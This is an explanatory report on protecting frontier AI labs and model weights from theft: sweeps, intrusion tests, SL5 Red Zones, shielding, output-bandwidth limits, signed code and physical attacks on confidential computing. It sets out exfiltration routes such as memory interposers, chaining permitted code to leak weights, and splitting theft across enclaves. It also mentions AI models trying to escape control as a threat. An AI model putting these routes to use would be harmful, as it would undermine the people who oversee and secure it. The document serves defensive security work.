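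An intact seal doesn't rule out tampering. Someone could have added something before the seal was applied, such as during delivery, or plugged a device into a socket on the outside of the case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include tamper protection for server racks at ISL4, and they recommend periodic deep inspections of highly sensitive devices starting at ISL3. Those inspections could find changes that a seal wouldn't show.

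### What a technical sweep can find

RAND's SL3 measures include frequent searches for intruders and routine, meticulous sweeps for unauthorised devices. RAND lists both under protection for the model weights, so a lab could follow the list in its data centres and still neglect the meeting rooms where staff discuss research.

A technical sweep combines several kinds of inspection because each misses something. In a physical search, the team looks behind screens, under tables and inside fittings for anything that doesn't belong. This is slow, but it can find a recorder that doesn't transmit, such as one plugged into the back of a television. It works best if the team has photographs and an inventory of the room. It is much less effective when the device is inside an object that everyone expects to see, as the Americans found in Moscow.

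Radio monitoring detects transmissions, so it can find a microphone that broadcasts to someone nearby if the microphone is transmitting during the inspection. It cannot find a recorder that only saves sound to a memory card. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list radio monitoring at ISL4, where they would also ban wireless internet from the secure facilities where staff work on insights. The ban would also make a stray signal easier to notice, because the room should have none.

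Some handheld detectors respond to the electronic components in a device, even if it is switched off. They can reveal a recorder inside a wooden table, but are less useful around televisions and video-conferencing systems, which contain many similar components.

A network scan lists the devices connected to the company's systems and flags any that nobody has registered. It may find a forgotten smart speaker or an unauthorised camera, but it won't find a device that never joins the network.

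The hardest device to spot may be one that the company bought. In 2018, researchers disclosed flaws that could let someone use Crestron touch panels, which were common in hotels and conference rooms, for covert monitoring. A search for foreign objects would miss a compromised panel because the panel belongs in the room. Guarding against this requires updating the device's software and inspecting its settings. In the most sensitive rooms, it may be simpler to have no microphones or cameras.

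A sweep also can't find equipment outside the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a directional microphone with an effective range of 150 metres. Defending against one requires windows and walls that block sound.

The frequency of sweeps matters as much as their quality. If a lab sweeps a room every 30 days and someone hides a device there on a random day, sweeps that never miss will find it after 15 days on average. If each sweep has only a 50 percent chance of finding the device, the average rises to 45 days. Weekly sweeps with the same 50 percent chance would find it after 10.5 days on average, sooner than perfect sweeps every 30 days.

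This calculation assumes that each sweep has an independent chance of finding a device. If the team's equipment can't detect a certain kind of device, the team can sweep every day and never find one, so a lab should vary its detection methods as well as repeat its sweeps.

### Authorised intrusion tests

RAND's SL3 measures also include penetration tests of buildings, in which a lab authorises outsiders to try to get in. The lab and the testers agree in advance on what the testers may touch and how they will prove who they are if a guard stops them. Most employees shouldn't know about the test, because they would be more careful than usual if they did.

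The results of an intrusion test are more useful as numbers than as a pass or fail. A tester might follow employees through 20 doors and record how many people challenge him, then time how long he can sit at an empty desk before anyone asks who he is. A lab that repeats the test every few months can tell whether its training is having any effect.

One experiment suggests that many companies would fail to stop someone inside their offices from seeing sensitive information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that in 2016, testers at 46 companies in eight countries tried to obtain such information just by looking at screens and workspaces. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment is ten years old, did not single out AI labs and measured what testers could read, not how easily an outsider could get into the building.

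A lab can test its sweeps in the same way, by hiding harmless devices and seeing how many the team finds. It should be careful about drawing conclusions from a few successes. If ten devices were hidden, a team that misses a quarter of devices would still find them all in about one test in 18.

A failed break-in is also weak evidence of safety, because it shows only that those testers couldn't get in with the time and money they had. A foreign intelligence service may spend a year preparing and won't follow the rules that testers agree to. A successful break-in is more informative, because it identifies a weakness that the lab can fix and then test again. Until the weakness is fixed, intruders who obtained the testers' report could use it to help them break in, so the lab should guard the report closely.

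## How is a secure AI building designed?

Designers have to plan for intruders before a server room is built. A lab can replace a weak lock in an afternoon if an intrusion test finds one, but a thin wall shared with another company is much harder to fix. The building should make intruders easy to detect early and slow them down enough for guards to reach them before they finish.

### Detection, delay and response

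This approach comes from nuclear security. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method developed at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that was simple enough to run on a hand-held programmable calculator. The user enters the chance of detecting an intruder at each stage, the time each stage takes him and the time guards need to respond. The method then calculates the probability of interruption, which is the chance that guards reach the intruder before he completes his task.

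The designer also has to decide which attackers the building should stop. Nuclear regulators set a design basis threat, a description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, tools and any help from inside. RAND's five operational capacities can serve a similar purpose for AI labs. A door that delays a lone burglar for four minutes might delay a trained team with cutting equipment for only one minute, so a delay figure means little without a description of the attacker.

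In an invented example, an intruder has to get past a fence, the building's outer door and the door of the server room. Each has a sensor that may detect him as he arrives, and each then delays him:

| Layer | Chance of detection | Delay | Time left to stop him if detected here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 1 minute | 8 minutes |
| Outer door | 0.7 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Server-room door | 0.9 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |

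If guards take five minutes to respond, they arrive in time after an alarm at the fence or the outer door, but a minute too late after one at the server-room door. The intruder therefore succeeds if the first two layers both miss him, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability of interruption is 0.85. If the guards take only three minutes, an alarm at any of the three layers is early enough. The probability that all three miss him is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015, so the probability of interruption rises to 0.985.

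The example shows that sensors are most useful far from what they protect, and barriers close to it. With a five-minute response, even a perfect sensor on the server-room door would add nothing. A stronger server-room door that took six minutes to get through would raise the probability to 0.985, as the faster guards did. Two extra minutes at the fence would make no difference, because they would pass before the intruder reached the last sensor.

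#### What the calculation assumes

Sandia National Laboratories (2005) counts an intruder as detected only when a sensor responds, the signal reaches the alarm station and somebody there assesses it. Suppose the sensor on the outer door works 95 percent of the time, 99 percent of its signals get through, and the guard judges 75 percent of them correctly. The chance of detection is then about 70 percent, and the guard's mistakes account for most of the missed detections. A lab with excellent sensors could still have a poor chance of catching anyone if its guards have got used to false alarms.

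The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. An intruder who has hacked the alarm system may get past all of them at once. If there is a 10 percent chance that he has done so, the 0.985 falls to about 0.89.

The times in the example are fixed, but real ones vary. If the guards take five minutes on nine nights out of ten and seven and a half on the tenth, the average probability of interruption drops from 0.85 to 0.815. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) presents a statistical treatment of delay for this kind of analysis.

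Bennett's method covers one route at a time, but a building has many. A later training tool, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, searches for the routes with the lowest probability of interruption. If that probability is only 0.6 at the loading bay in the example, a well-informed intruder will enter there, so better sensors on the fence will not help.

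Interruption also means only that the guards arrive in time. They still have to stop whoever they find.

#### What he came for, and whether he works there

An intruder who reaches the server room may still have to copy the weights. For the 2.1-terabyte model described earlier, this takes 35 minutes with a fast pocket-sized drive, which gives the guards far more time to respond than any door in the example does. Photographing a whiteboard takes seconds, so the same building can protect weights well but research ideas badly.

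An insider with permission to enter the server room walks through the gate, uses his badge at both doors and sets off none of the three sensors. His chance of detection is zero at every layer, so the probability of interruption is zero however fast the guards are. The building can still keep him out of rooms he doesn't need or make it hard to bring in a recorder, but the lab needs other controls to notice what he does once he is inside.

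### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. According to Thiergart, the group had around 40 people that May. When the standard appeared in March 2026, the task force's technical track alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators.

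The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). This suggests that people who run security at the labs took the work seriously, but the standard states that being listed doesn't imply endorsement, and helping with it didn't commit either company to adopting it.

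The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and is expected to change significantly. It is not a law or government rule. It mainly covers things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised hardware, and leaves many ordinary controls for later versions.

The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating its own AI research, when its models would be especially valuable to a rival state. The Task Force doesn't expect every lab to operate at SL5 all the time.

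### Red Zones and Black Zones

The standard's building rules draw on ICD 705, a 2010 US intelligence directive on Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the rooms or buildings where officials handle classified intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues replace classified information with a lab's protected models and secrets, and government clearances with the highest of their own staff tiers.

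The design divides a lab's premises into two kinds of area. A Red Zone is a hardened area where staff may store or process protected information, and any system with network access to that information must be inside one. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. Both can be in the same building, so a reception desk or canteen might be in a Black Zone a few metres from a Red Zone.

Red Zones can also be in different cities. Researchers in a San Francisco office could work over an encrypted link with a fortified data centre elsewhere, but their office would have to follow the same rules as the data centre. Otherwise an intruder could target the office instead.

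Thiergart and colleagues also want layers of security around each Red Zone, such as fences and controlled areas, to increase the chance of detecting someone before he reaches its walls. These layers would provide the early detection described in the invented example.

#### Walls, windows and sound

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone have to form an enclosure with no gaps. In many ordinary offices, the partition walls stop at a suspended ceiling, and sound or even a person can pass through the space above. Ducts, power cables and fire-suppression pipes have to go through the enclosure, and the builder must make sure these openings don't weaken it.

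Windows are banned unless a safety code requires one, in which case it must not open and must be shielded against radio and optical signals. These rules keep out burglars and protect screens and whiteboards from a camera across the street.

The enclosure also has to meet Sound Group 3 or 4, two US government ratings for sound insulation. At Group 3, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but should not be able to understand it. That would help against directional microphones, but not against a recorder already in the room.

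#### Doors and alarms

Every entrance to and exit from a Red Zone needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so that one has to close before the other opens. Sensors check for a second person, and the person entering needs more than one proof of identity. The vestibule is meant to stop tailgating and badge sharing. A lobby like Anthropic's would not normally be in a Red Zone.

Alarms must cover all the entry points, and motion detectors must cover the space inside. The time allowed for guards to respond depends on how the lab stores its secrets:

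- **Open storage:** five minutes, if protected material is accessible outside locked containers.
- **Closed storage:** 15 minutes, if it is in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty.

A 15-minute guard response would be too slow in the invented example, because the intruder needs only eight minutes. If he also had to spend 20 minutes opening a safe, an alarm at any of the three layers would give the guards enough time, and the probability of interruption would again be 0.985. A safe can therefore make up for slower guards. A working server hall can't be kept in a safe, so a data centre would presumably have to meet the five-minute rule.

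#### Cables and certificates

No wireless devices, including phones, may operate in a Red Zone. All equipment must be wired, which also makes a hidden transmitter easier to notice.

Some cables still have to leave the zone. Traffic from a Weight Enclave, the isolated set of machines with direct access to protected weights, must run through a protected distribution system, which combines hardened conduit with alarms. This applies even to encrypted traffic between buildings. Encryption should prevent a thief from reading the traffic on a tapped cable, while the conduit makes the cable harder to tap and the alarm alerts guards to an attempt.

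The weakest part of the scheme may be the final certification, because the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would decide whether a Red Zone meets the rules. That person works for a company that may have spent a great deal on the building and wants to start using it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how much assurance self-certification provides compared with government accreditation.

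### Signals that leak through walls

Computers, screens and cables give off faint radio waves, and the power they draw changes with what they are doing. A listener outside the room may be able to reconstruct some of the information they handle from these signals. Nevo, RAND's lead author, lists these signals among the possible routes to a lab's data in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. None of the AI cases described earlier involved this technique, which takes more skill and equipment than hiding a recorder.

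The US standards against such leaks are called TEMPEST. The SL5 standard requires Red Zones to have metal shielding to keep radio signals in, and dedicated power conditioning to limit what anyone can learn from the power line. The builder should include both from the start as far as possible. Racks that process protected models need their own shielded enclosures, built to NSA specification 94-106.

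Engineers measure shielding in decibels. Every 10 decibels divides a signal's power by ten, so 20 decibels divides it by 100. Manufacturers commonly offer enclosures for this specification that provide 100 decibels, which divides the power by ten billion. In open space, a listener would have to move 100,000 times farther away for the signal to weaken as much, for example from ten metres to 1,000 kilometres.

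A shielded rack performs like this only while its door is shut and its seals are intact. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether AI racks need the full specification or a reduced one. The choice could greatly affect cost, since a data centre may have thousands of racks and technicians have to open them for repairs.

### RAND's levels compared

RAND's 2024 benchmarks show what each level adds to the demands on a building:

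| Level | Main physical measures for the weights | Offices and other premises |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly in a standard cloud provider's guarded data centres | No specific building measures |
| SL2 | Authorised people only; restricted and logged visits | Cameras, alarms and guards; the lab's own badge readers on secure areas; shredding |
| SL3 | Two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space; searches for intruders about hourly and for devices about monthly | Authorised break-in tests |
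| SL4 | Guards and digital systems on every route; paper and digital entry logs; no phones, laptops or USB sticks nearby; protection from the simplest TEMPEST attacks | No unauthorised devices near the network, with exceptions that depend on how strict the lab is |
| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody alone with the system; inspections about weekly for drill holes or replaced cables; SCIF-like protection from leaking signals | Protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

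A lab can meet RAND's first two security levels without designing anything. Standard cloud providers already have guards and restrict entry, which satisfies the SL2 requirement for guarded data centres. SL3 takes more effort, but many of its measures are routines, such as searches and tests, that a lab could introduce in an existing building. The rule about two checkpoints, however, may require new doors or a different floor plan.

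SL4 places stricter demands on the building. Equipment that stores weights can't share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall next to an untrusted space. One person, or even two acting together, must not be able to reach it without further approval. RAND rules out any cloud service that doesn't give the lab at least a separate room for its hardware, so a lab that rents racks in a shared hall can't reach SL4 just by hiring more guards.

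For SL5, RAND calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its top-secret compartmented intelligence. The Task Force similarly turned to the SCIF rules, although its own standard covers a wider range of secrets. RAND mostly lists what a lab should do in the building, while Thiergart and colleagues give more detail on how to construct it. No controlled test has shown how many break-ins either set of measures prevents, although the government has long used the SCIF rules.

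### Why the plans come before the building

Some protections depend on the site and layout, which the lab chooses at the start. A lab can't easily remove the windows from a rented office block, or create a fence and controlled areas around a building that opens straight onto the street. Other protections are easy to add later. For example, a lab can hire guards in weeks or put a new access reader on a door.

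Shielding is particularly hard to retrofit because it has to be continuous. In a working server hall, builders would have to shield the walls, floor, ceiling and doors, as well as every hole for a pipe or cable. The lab might have to shut down the computers and let a construction crew work next to its most valuable hardware for months. Those workers would be a security risk, as in East Timor.

Organisations with long experience of protecting secrets bring in security staff early. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, involves them in the conceptual design and requires a formal security review before construction begins. *Facility safeguarding*, an archived manual from Public Services and Procurement Canada, similarly advised government contractors to consult the security programme early to avoid or reduce the cost of a retrofit.

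This explains the Task Force's six-month target. A lab could build the enclosure, vestibules and cable routes now but run the site under ordinary rules. If it later needed SL5, it would have to change its procedures and staff access rather than the building. The lab might never need the features it had paid for. But a lab that waited until the threat was obvious would have to protect its models in an unsuitable building while it put up another one.

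A site that is to be ready in 2028 needs a secure design well before then, but the standard is not yet final. Thiergart and colleagues have yet to decide how to isolate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share, and whether machines with access to weights need a separate rack, room or building. A lab that builds now has to guess. It would be safer to leave space for the stricter option than to assume that the final rules will be lenient.

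### A rulebook for rooms of documents

Architects, builders and security officers have used ICD 705 for years, and a lab that wants a secure meeting room can follow it closely. A SCIF is typically a place where a limited number of people read, write and talk. They can lock their papers in a safe and turn off their computers when they leave.

A large data centre is harder to fit into the same rules. Its computers run all night, and technicians may have to replace failed parts every day. It also needs far more openings for power and cooling, although its enclosure is supposed to have no weak points. Ten desktop computers in a reading room might give off three kilowatts of heat, while a data centre that uses 100 megawatts gives off more than 30,000 times as much.

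Engineers can carry heat out in water pipes, or let air through metal honeycombs that block radio waves. Both methods work, but each adds parts to build, inspect and repair. Shielding only the racks with access to the weights may be more practical than shielding an entire hall, which is probably why the standard has separate rules for racks.

Some of the SCIF rules would also achieve little in a server hall. Sound insulation, for example, protects conversations, and few people discuss secrets there. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the fit is imperfect and suggest that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705, with additional sets of rules for AI data centres and for SCIFs in which people work with AI.

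Others see the same gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centres for frontier training as a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value in one place and attract states and sophisticated insiders. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which draws on experience with supercomputers. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) links the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations, so it is an early step towards such standards and does not yet replace ICD 705.

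### Weights alone, or ideas as well

How much of ICD 705 a lab needs depends on what it is trying to protect. Thiergart and colleagues distinguish a lab worried only about the theft of weights and cryptographic keys from one also worried about sabotage, stolen algorithmic insights and AI models that try to escape its control. They don't publish a list of the rules each lab needs, but readers can infer much of it from the size of each secret.

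The think tank IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can pass on a model's weights by word of mouth, so a lab protecting only weights would gain little from sound insulation. It would still need solid walls, vestibules, alarms and a quick response to keep thieves away from the machines.

A camera across the street could capture a password on a screen or a diagram on a whiteboard through a window, but not the trillions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Server halls lose little by having no windows, since computers don't need daylight. Windowless offices are much harder on the people who work in them, and the main reason to require them is to protect ideas.

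TEMPEST shielding is harder to drop. A leaking signal would probably be too slow to carry a whole model, but it could carry a cryptographic key. Even a lab that didn't try to protect its research ideas would have to shield the places where it handles keys, or keep those keys inside hardware that never reveals them.

The largest difference is how much of the company has to move behind these walls. For weights and keys, the lab might be able to confine Red Zones to its server halls and a few control rooms. Algorithmic insights are spread much more widely, so protecting them to the same standard would bring the researchers' offices and meeting rooms inside as well. Hundreds of people would then work without windows, phones or wireless headsets. This would hamper their research, and the lab would have to weigh that harm against the value of the secrets it hoped to keep.

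## What protects the weights from someone already inside the data centre?

A data centre has to let some people past its walls, guards and vestibules to keep running. Technicians replace failed drives, vendors repair cooling equipment and carriers deliver new servers. What any of them could steal at the rack depends on where the weights are at the time. The weights may be on a drive, moving to a chip, inside the chip during a computation, or on old hardware about to leave the building.

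### In storage

A technician who pulls a drive out of a server has every file on it, but if the lab encrypted the weights, he can't read them without the key. RAND calls for 128-bit encryption at SL1 and 256-bit at SL2.

From SL3 upwards, the lab should keep the weights in a few centrally managed places, because fewer copies mean fewer racks to guard. It shouldn't share the machines that hold them with other organisations or use those machines for less secure work. At SL5, RAND would also remove every backup method of recovering a lost key. That would end the emergency access that worried its experts, but if a lab lost the key to a copy of its model, it could never open that copy again.

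Encryption alone doesn't stop someone with physical access to the server, because they may be able to alter it to capture the key, as an attacker could with a laptop left in a hotel room.

### The Weight Enclave

Under the SL5 standard, every machine with direct access to protected weights belongs in a Weight Enclave. Each enclave is in a single facility and is part of a larger network with no outside connections. Researchers work in this larger network and can send requests to the model from it. Training and any research that examines the weights themselves happen inside the enclave.

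Only signed code may run on the data centre's machines. The lab tests a program and then attaches a digital signature, a string of digits that the machines can check against the lab's key. Changing a single character of the program makes the check fail. An intruder who plugged in a keyboard should therefore be unable to run his own program to copy the weights.

This rule would slow research, because a programmer who normally tries ten small changes in an afternoon would have to get each one tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues reduce the burden by letting unreviewed experiments run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

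Signed code can still be dangerous. RAND gives the example of a harmless-looking program that returns a single weight when given its position. Someone could run it repeatedly until they had the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips can't stop someone from combining permitted steps in this way. They suggest having the chip check that steps run in an approved order, or merging many steps into one block that the lab has verified as a whole. They don't yet know whether either method is practical for training and research.

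### The limit on outgoing data

Malicious code that gets into the enclave still has to send the weights out. The SL5 standard therefore requires a hardware limit on the speed of outgoing data. RAND suggests cables with limited bandwidth, which a hacker can't speed up by taking over the software. The limit slows a theft even if the theft goes unnoticed.

Copying the 2.1-terabyte model from the earlier example out of the enclave would take about 4.7 hours at one gigabit a second and 194 days at one megabit a second.

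A thief could shorten the copying time by compressing the weights. The example model uses 16 bits for each weight, but RAND advises labs to assume that a thief will copy only four bits, because models still perform decently at that precision. This cuts the model to a quarter of its size and the copying time at one megabit a second to about 49 days. Part of a model may also be useful on its own, so RAND recommends setting the limit as if the model were a tenth of its size or less.

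RAND's example limit for SL4 is much stricter. The data leaving in a year may total no more than 5 percent of the size of the weights, which for this model is 105 gigabytes, or an average of about 27 kilobits a second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole model | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.7 hours | 1.2 hours | 28 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 194 days | 49 days | 19 days |
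| 27 kilobits a second | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen a specific limit. Any limit works only if the lab needs to send out far less data than the model contains. If a token takes up four bytes of text, a limit of 27 kilobits a second allows about 830 tokens a second. That may be enough for a research team, but eight customers each receiving 100 tokens a second would use nearly all of it. A lab that uses the model mainly for its own research can save capacity by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only results.

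RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. The arithmetic partly supports both sides, because a limit strict enough to delay a thief for years would rule out a large public service.

The lab also has to consider the combined capacity of every route out. If it had ten enclaves, each with its own one-megabit connection, a thief who controlled them all could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in 19 days instead of 194. Individual allowances also add up. One of RAND's examples for SL3 allows up to 50 accounts one gigabyte of output each per month. A dishonest researcher with one account would need almost 44 years to remove the compressed model, but someone who had taken over all 50 would need less than 11 months.

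### Drives carried by hand

Someone at the rack can ignore the limit and plug in a drive. At a gigabyte a second, copying the compressed model to a pocket-sized drive would take under nine minutes. RAND's SL4 measures therefore include taking out wireless parts and removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy. These measures make repairs harder. At SL5, RAND would forbid technicians from connecting an outside device even to diagnose a critical fault, so the lab would have to accept longer outages.

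The SL5 standard requires people to carry weights on drives. It prohibits direct network connections between enclaves, so any transfer over the size limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. A lab that trained a model in one city and ran it in another would have to transport a complete copy by vehicle.

A thief who stole the drive would get only encrypted data if the key travelled separately. Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" without listing them. Sensible ones would include a sealed container, a record of each drive's serial number and a check on arrival. At SL3 and above, RAND already expects several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy of the weights.

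Training one model across several sites would be much harder to protect. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange their updates once a day on physical drives. That would mean at least 365 deliveries a year, and on any of them someone could steal the drive or swap it for one carrying malicious software. The researchers haven't settled whether an encrypted long-distance link could be safe enough to replace the drives.

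Isolated networks also develop connections by accident. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on classified networks that test for it. RAND recommends installing software inside the protected system that constantly tries to contact the internet, so that the lab can find these connections before a thief does.

### Loading the weights into a chip

On an ordinary server, the weights pass from a drive through the host computer's main memory to an accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. If the host decrypts them on the way, anyone who controls the host can copy them.

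In the SL5 design, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. The accelerator blocks the host from its memory before decrypting anything, then encrypts whatever the host is allowed to receive. Large models run on many accelerators, so the traffic between them is also encrypted, and a technician who tapped a connection would learn very little.

Attestation is meant to prove to the lab, before it sends the weights, that it is dealing with a genuine chip running approved code. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it measures its own firmware, the basic software that controls it, and signs the result with that key. The lab releases the decryption key for the weights only after checking the signature and the measurements. If a technician had installed altered firmware, the measurements would be wrong and the lab would withhold the decryption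 key.

Attestation is worthless if someone extracts the signing key, because they can then forge it for any machine. Attestation also doesn't prove that nobody has added a device to the server.

Today's accelerators fall short of the SL5 design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. Sharing a machine is also risky. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw, LeftoverLocals, that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory. RAND says that data could include model weights.

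### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Processor makers already sell a partial version of this protection, called confidential computing. The processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step in protecting weights. But RAND specified that it should resist physical attacks, and in 2024 the versions for AI chips did not.

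In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that exploit that gap, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot, so the attacker has to open the server. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on processors with DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail worked with the newer DDR5, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system.

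In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report extracting attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and signing keys from a protected program on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, while earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The other two attacks may be similarly affordable. The Battering RAM paper, listed in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, describes its interposer attacks as "low-cost" in its title.

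#### Why the encryption failed

Battering RAM and TEE.fail both exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value as long as the key doesn't change. An eavesdropper who can't read the data can still see when a value repeats, and may eventually work out a secret from the pattern.

Intel's earlier version for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version protects up to a terabyte, which a large AI model may well need. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update, so a full repair will require new hardware.

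#### What this means for AI chips

Nvidia's confidential computing depends on the server's main processor, so it was affected too. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected programs, in part by presenting proof from a different computer as their own. A lab that trusted such proof could send its weights to a machine whose operator could read them.

Their targets were blockchain services and small AI applications, not a frontier lab. Stealing a short key is also much easier than capturing terabytes of weights from memory. But a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the model may need only the key.

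*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. Guards and locked cabinets would not prevent such an attack, because it does not require opening the server.

#### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks such as TEE.fail outside the threat model, the set of dangers their products are designed to resist. SecurityWeek reports that both companies published advisories, but according to SC Media, neither planned to issue mitigations. Thiergart and colleagues write that the threat models of commercial products generally exclude physical attacks.

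The companies' reply is reasonable, since they designed these features for data centres whose operators keep strangers away from the machines. *TEE Anchor* also describes closely guarded sites as harder to attack in this way. But the reply does little to reassure a lab that is worried about its own technicians or its landlord's. The chips are safe only if the people near them are trustworthy, and the lab hoped to avoid relying on that assumption.

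Some operators now check that a processor is in a known secure location, or accept only processors on an approved list. Either check would stop a thief from using a forged proof to obtain weights for a machine at home, but neither would stop a technician who fitted an interposer to an approved server. The lab might still catch him, because he would have to open the server and disturb its memory. The lab should therefore inspect a server after any unexplained shutdown or if a memory module is missing.

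### Tamper protection

The weights have to be unencrypted while the accelerator uses them, so an attacker may target the chip itself. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover every part of the accelerator where secret data is readable, including its memory and the component that holds the keys. Sensors could detect an attempt to open the chip and make the chip erase its secrets.

The SL5 standard leaves the choice of sensors to each lab. A false alarm could interrupt a long training run, so a lab may be tempted to make its sensors less sensitive. The lab would lose less work in a false alarm if it regularly saved encrypted copies of the unfinished model, although each copy would need protection too.

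No tamper protection is perfect. Researchers have used lasers and extreme cold to get secrets out of chips and memory, although RAND expects few attackers other than state agencies to develop the skill. Tamper protection should therefore stop most dishonest technicians, but may only delay a foreign intelligence service that has taken a chip away.

### Disposal

RAND describes discarded storage as an easy, low-risk opportunity for a thief, and says several companies have thrown out hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

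If everything on the drive was encrypted, the lab can make the data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. This is quick and works even if the drive is too damaged to wipe. It fails if someone copied the key earlier or if unencrypted files ended up on the drive by mistake, so it is safer to shred the drive as well.

Warranty repairs are a less obvious danger. A vendor may want a faulty drive or accelerator back in exchange for a new one, but the lab can't easily wipe a drive that won't switch on. For machines that have held weights, the lab could negotiate the right to keep and destroy failed parts, and check each part's serial number against a record of destruction. This would cost little compared with training the model.

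### Tampering before delivery

A server can be compromised before it reaches the lab. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing could add a hidden way in that bypasses every other protection. The altered chip could bypass even attestation by signing false reports about itself.

The clearest historical example of a manufacturer controlled by spies is Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the secrets of dozens of countries for decades. Customers who guarded every delivery could still have received compromised machines.

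The SL5 standard calls for labs to inspect critical hardware before use, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests. It also calls for them to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that they block the host from accessing their memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware.

Testing a sample is better at finding widespread faults than at finding a targeted attack. Suppose a lab buys 10,000 accelerators and tests 100 at random. If someone has tampered with 100 of the 10,000, the sample has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one is compromised, the chance is 1 percent. Even when the sample includes a compromised accelerator, testing could miss a well-hidden change that doesn't affect any of the features being tested.

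Buying from more than one supplier helps where the lab has a choice. On links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a secret weakness in one does not expose the traffic. A lab can't do the same with accelerators, because a second chip doesn't protect weights that the first has already decrypted. The lab has to influence the chip's design instead, and Thiergart and colleagues say new security features take years to develop.

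Suppliers of building services matter too. RAND describes how attackers reached the network of the retailer Target through its heating and cooling system, in a breach that exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. AI data centres depend on cooling, so a cooling contractor's maintenance connection needs the same scrutiny as a new server.

### Leased data centres

In a leased data centre, encryption still protects the data on a stolen drive, but the landlord's staff can spend a long time near the machines. If the landlord also runs the cameras, the lab may have to ask the landlord for evidence against the landlord's own staff.

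At SL3, RAND wants the lab itself or a high-end professional security service to handle physical security, rather than the owner of the building. At SL4, third parties must never have access to the weights or the protected machines. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its SL4 requirements for storing weights, though a more specialised service might.

A landlord's guarding can also be poor. The robbery at the Chicago data centre mentioned earlier was the fourth break-in there in two years. The thieves took equipment worth thousands of dollars, but a lab with its weights on a stolen server could have lost much more.

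Confidential computing was meant to make this arrangement safer by shielding a customer's data from the company that runs the machines. The 2025 attacks weaken that protection most at a leased site. An outsider who got into the server room would need to fit an interposer and also gain control of the operating system. A cloud provider's own staff may already have access to both the hardware and the operating system, so Chuang and colleagues tell users to make sure they can trust their cloud provider.

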